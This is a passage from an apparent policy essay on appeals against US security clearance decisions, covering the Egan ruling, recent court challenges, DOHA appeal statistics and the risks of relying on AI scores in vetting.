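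The order also gives some legal support to a human final decision. It calls eligibility a discretionary decision based on "judgments by appropriately trained adjudicative personnel". Software that refused clearances on its own would be hard to reconcile with that wording. Software that grants clearances in simple cases is easier to defend, since officials wrote its rules in advance and arguably exercised their judgement then. A model that had learned its own criteria from old cases would fit the wording less well. But the wording does not specify how adjudicators should reach their judgements, so an adjudicator who signed off a score after a quick look might well comply.

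Beyond this minimum, the appeal process and its deadlines vary, so Walsh and colleagues advise applicants to ask the agency or their security office about them. Contractors in the Pentagon's industrial security programme can have a hearing before a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), which also has an appeal board.

### Thomas Egan's case

An employee who loses a clearance is unlikely to persuade an outside body that the decision was wrong. The Navy refused Egan a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. He replied that he had paid his debt to society, had not understood that the form asked about older convictions, and had not had a problem with alcohol for three years. His supervisors vouched for him, but the Navy was not persuaded and removed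 him from his job before its own appeals board had ruled.

Egan then went to the Merit Systems Protection Board, where an official ruled in his favour. She held that the Navy had to specify its criteria, prove the conduct and show that it had weighed the circumstances fairly. The full board reversed her ruling, an appeals court reversed the board, and the Supreme Court sided with the Navy. The board may check whether the agency denied the clearance, whether the job required one and whether the agency followed the procedures, but not whether the denial was justified.

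In *Egan*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave two main reasons for limiting outside review of clearance decisions. The President's authority over classified information comes largely from the Constitution, and a clearance decision is a prediction about future behaviour, which the Court thought outsiders lacked the expertise to second-guess. The Court added that outsiders could not determine "what constitutes an acceptable margin of error", so the agency decides how many innocent people it will reject in order to catch one more spy.

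Courts defer to adjudicators partly because adjudicators know how to protect secrets. An adjudicator who merely accepts a supplier's AI score uses none of that knowledge, so an agency that relied on the score would weaken this argument for deference. A court might still defer, because the argument from presidential power does not depend on how accurate the prediction is.

In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argues that officials have read too much into the case. It began as a question about what Congress intended, and in Fisher's view the Court strayed from that question when it discussed the President's powers. This matters because Congress can rewrite a statute. The Court wrote that judges are reluctant to intervene in these matters unless Congress "specifically has provided otherwise". Congress later did so for whistleblowers, whose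 retaliation claims an inspector general can investigate. It could do something similar for mistaken identity without letting a court decide whom to trust with secrets.

### Challenges that courts have heard

*Egan* has narrow exceptions. According to FEDweek, the federal appeals court in Washington has ruled that judges may hear constitutional challenges to how an agency gathers information for a clearance decision. An employee might try to use this ruling to challenge software that scans private messages, but it would not help someone who claims the agency misread an accurate record.

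Investigators' methods sometimes go wrong. In January 2026 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2026) raised concerns about interviews in the FBI's clearance investigations. One investigation concerned an employee who had entered a restricted area near the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and later lost their clearance. Investigators asked some witnesses about the employee's political support for a president. The complaint that prompted the inquiry dated from June 2024, so even a successful complaint can take a long time to have an effect.

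Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represented the whistleblower behind President Trump's first impeachment, brought the most prominent recent challenge. In December 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) blocked the administration's summary revocation of his clearance. Four earlier rulings had favored law firms that the government had punished for representing its opponents. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored*, the judge found that the administration had acted in retribution and without the usual individual assessment. The government appealed, arguing that *Egan* bars courts from reviewing such a revocation.

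Zaid's case is about retaliation, so the order is limited. PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* reports that the government may still revoke or suspend his clearance for independent reasons. An ordinary employee with a false alert would find it much harder to show a constitutional violation. The judge's concern about the missing individual assessment is more relevant to them, since an agency that revoked clearances on a score alone would also skip that assessment.

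In April 2026 a federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against a former Homeland Security employee who said the department had stalled his clearance in retaliation for his complaints of disability discrimination. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that the court called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit". This appears to mean that judges can take such a case but may not review the merits of the clearance decision.

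Judges may be more willing to require an agency to hear an appeal than to decide the appeal themselves. In 2026 another appeals court required the CIA and ODNI to let intelligence officers appeal after the agencies fired them over diversity and accessibility assignments, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The panel was split, and its ruling concerned dismissals, not clearances. Law360's *Feds Seek Full 4th Circ. Review Of DEI Firings Row* reports that the government has asked the full court to review the ruling.

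### Twenty years of contractors' appeals

Because the courts are mostly closed to these cases, the agencies' own appeals matter more. Miller (2018), in *Data Analysis of Security Clearance Appeal Decisions*, a draft study from Carnegie Mellon University, collected 20,514 DOHA decisions from 1996 to 2016. Judges refused a clearance in 13,623 (about 66 per cent) and granted one in 6,112 (about 30 per cent). The outcome of the rest was unknown or undecided. Miller gives slightly higher percentages, 68 and 31.

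The 30 per cent is only roughly the success rate for appeals, and it is not a false-positive rate. Miller counted hearings and appeal-board rulings together, so some people may appear twice. People who pursue a case may have better evidence than those who give up. Judges must resolve doubts against the applicant, so some of the people who lost were probably no risk. The decisions also predate the current guidelines (SEAD 4) and the enrolment of all cleared defence staff in continuous vetting.

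Very few of the cases were related to spying. Money was an issue in 52 per cent and personal conduct, which includes dishonesty, in 36 per cent. None involved the guideline on allegiance to the United States. Miller found two acts that fitted a definition of espionage, and both were closer to industrial spying than to betraying the country.

Honesty mattered most to the outcome of a case. Miller examined a sample of 5,043 cases for lies on the application or to an investigator, and modelled how such lies affected the outcome. The last column is calculated from the model's coefficients.

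| Alleged lie | Share of sample | Chance of getting a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge found a deliberate lie | 56% | 5% |
| No allegation | 35% | 41% |
| Applicant rebutted the allegation | 9% | 58% |

Only about one in seven of the people accused of lying rebutted the accusation. The sample had a higher refusal rate than the full set, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. We also can't conclude from the model that a lie caused each refusal, because a judge who distrusts someone may both find that they lied and refuse the clearance. Still, the gap is large enough that an appeal can depend on exactly what someone told an investigator. Executive Order 12968 lets agencies keep either a recording or a written summary of a personal appearance. If AI starts writing those summaries, a recording would be much safer, because one misreported answer could make an honest mistake look like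 a lie.

Results also varied by foreign country. Applicants with ties to India got a clearance in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 37 per cent for China and 36 per cent for Iran. Miller connects these differences with how actively each country spies on the United States. That may be a sound reason for caution, but an applicant whose parents live in Tianjin has no control over China's spying.

Appeals at this rate would repair only a small part of the damage from a poor screening system. In the earlier example, a good review still left 100 innocent people labelled as risks. If half of them appealed and 30 per cent of those won, 15 would clear their names, leaving 85 still wrongly labelled.

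### Appealing against secret evidence

Secrecy makes an appeal harder, because people cannot answer an accusation they have not seen. But the evidence behind an alert is often not secret. Helen's default is in her credit file, and the agency can tell her the lender, the amount and the date without revealing how its software weighs debts. If the agency told her only that it had "financial concerns", she would have to guess what it meant, and a wrong guess could look evasive.

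When the evidence really is secret, such as an informant's report, the agency should give the employee a summary specific enough to rebut. An employee told "You met a foreign official in Vienna in March" could prove that they were in hospital that month, which they could not do if told only of "concerns about foreign contacts". If even the month would expose the informant, a lawyer with a clearance could read the full report and argue against it on the employee's behalf. This is a weaker safeguard than a good summary because the lawyer could not ask the employee about the secret parts.

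The appeal also needs a new decision-maker. The order's panel is a good model because most of its members come from outside the security field and have less reason to defend the original decision. Like the first reviewer, panel members should see the score only after the other evidence.

A deadline is useful only if something happens when the agency misses it. Restoring pay would be safer than automatically restoring access, which could let a real spy benefit from a slow office. An unpaid employee's salary could resume after 90 days unless a senior official gave written reasons to extend the suspension. The agency would then start to bear the cost of its delay, and the employee would still have no access to secrets.

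A successful appeal achieves little if other databases still hold the mistaken entry. In *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, which did not involve AI, an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form and mistakenly put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The government eventually conceded that she was not a threat, but it traced and corrected the mistaken entries across its databases only after she sued and a judge ordered it to in 2014.

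A vetting agency should log everyone who is sent an employee's label, send each of them any correction and ask them to confirm that they have made it. If five offices hold a copy and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of correcting it, the chance that all five do so is 59 per cent. The agency also has to correct the data its software has kept. Otherwise, an employee who wins an appeal could remain in the training data as an example of an insider threat, or still be subject to the lower alert threshold that the system set when it first flagged them.
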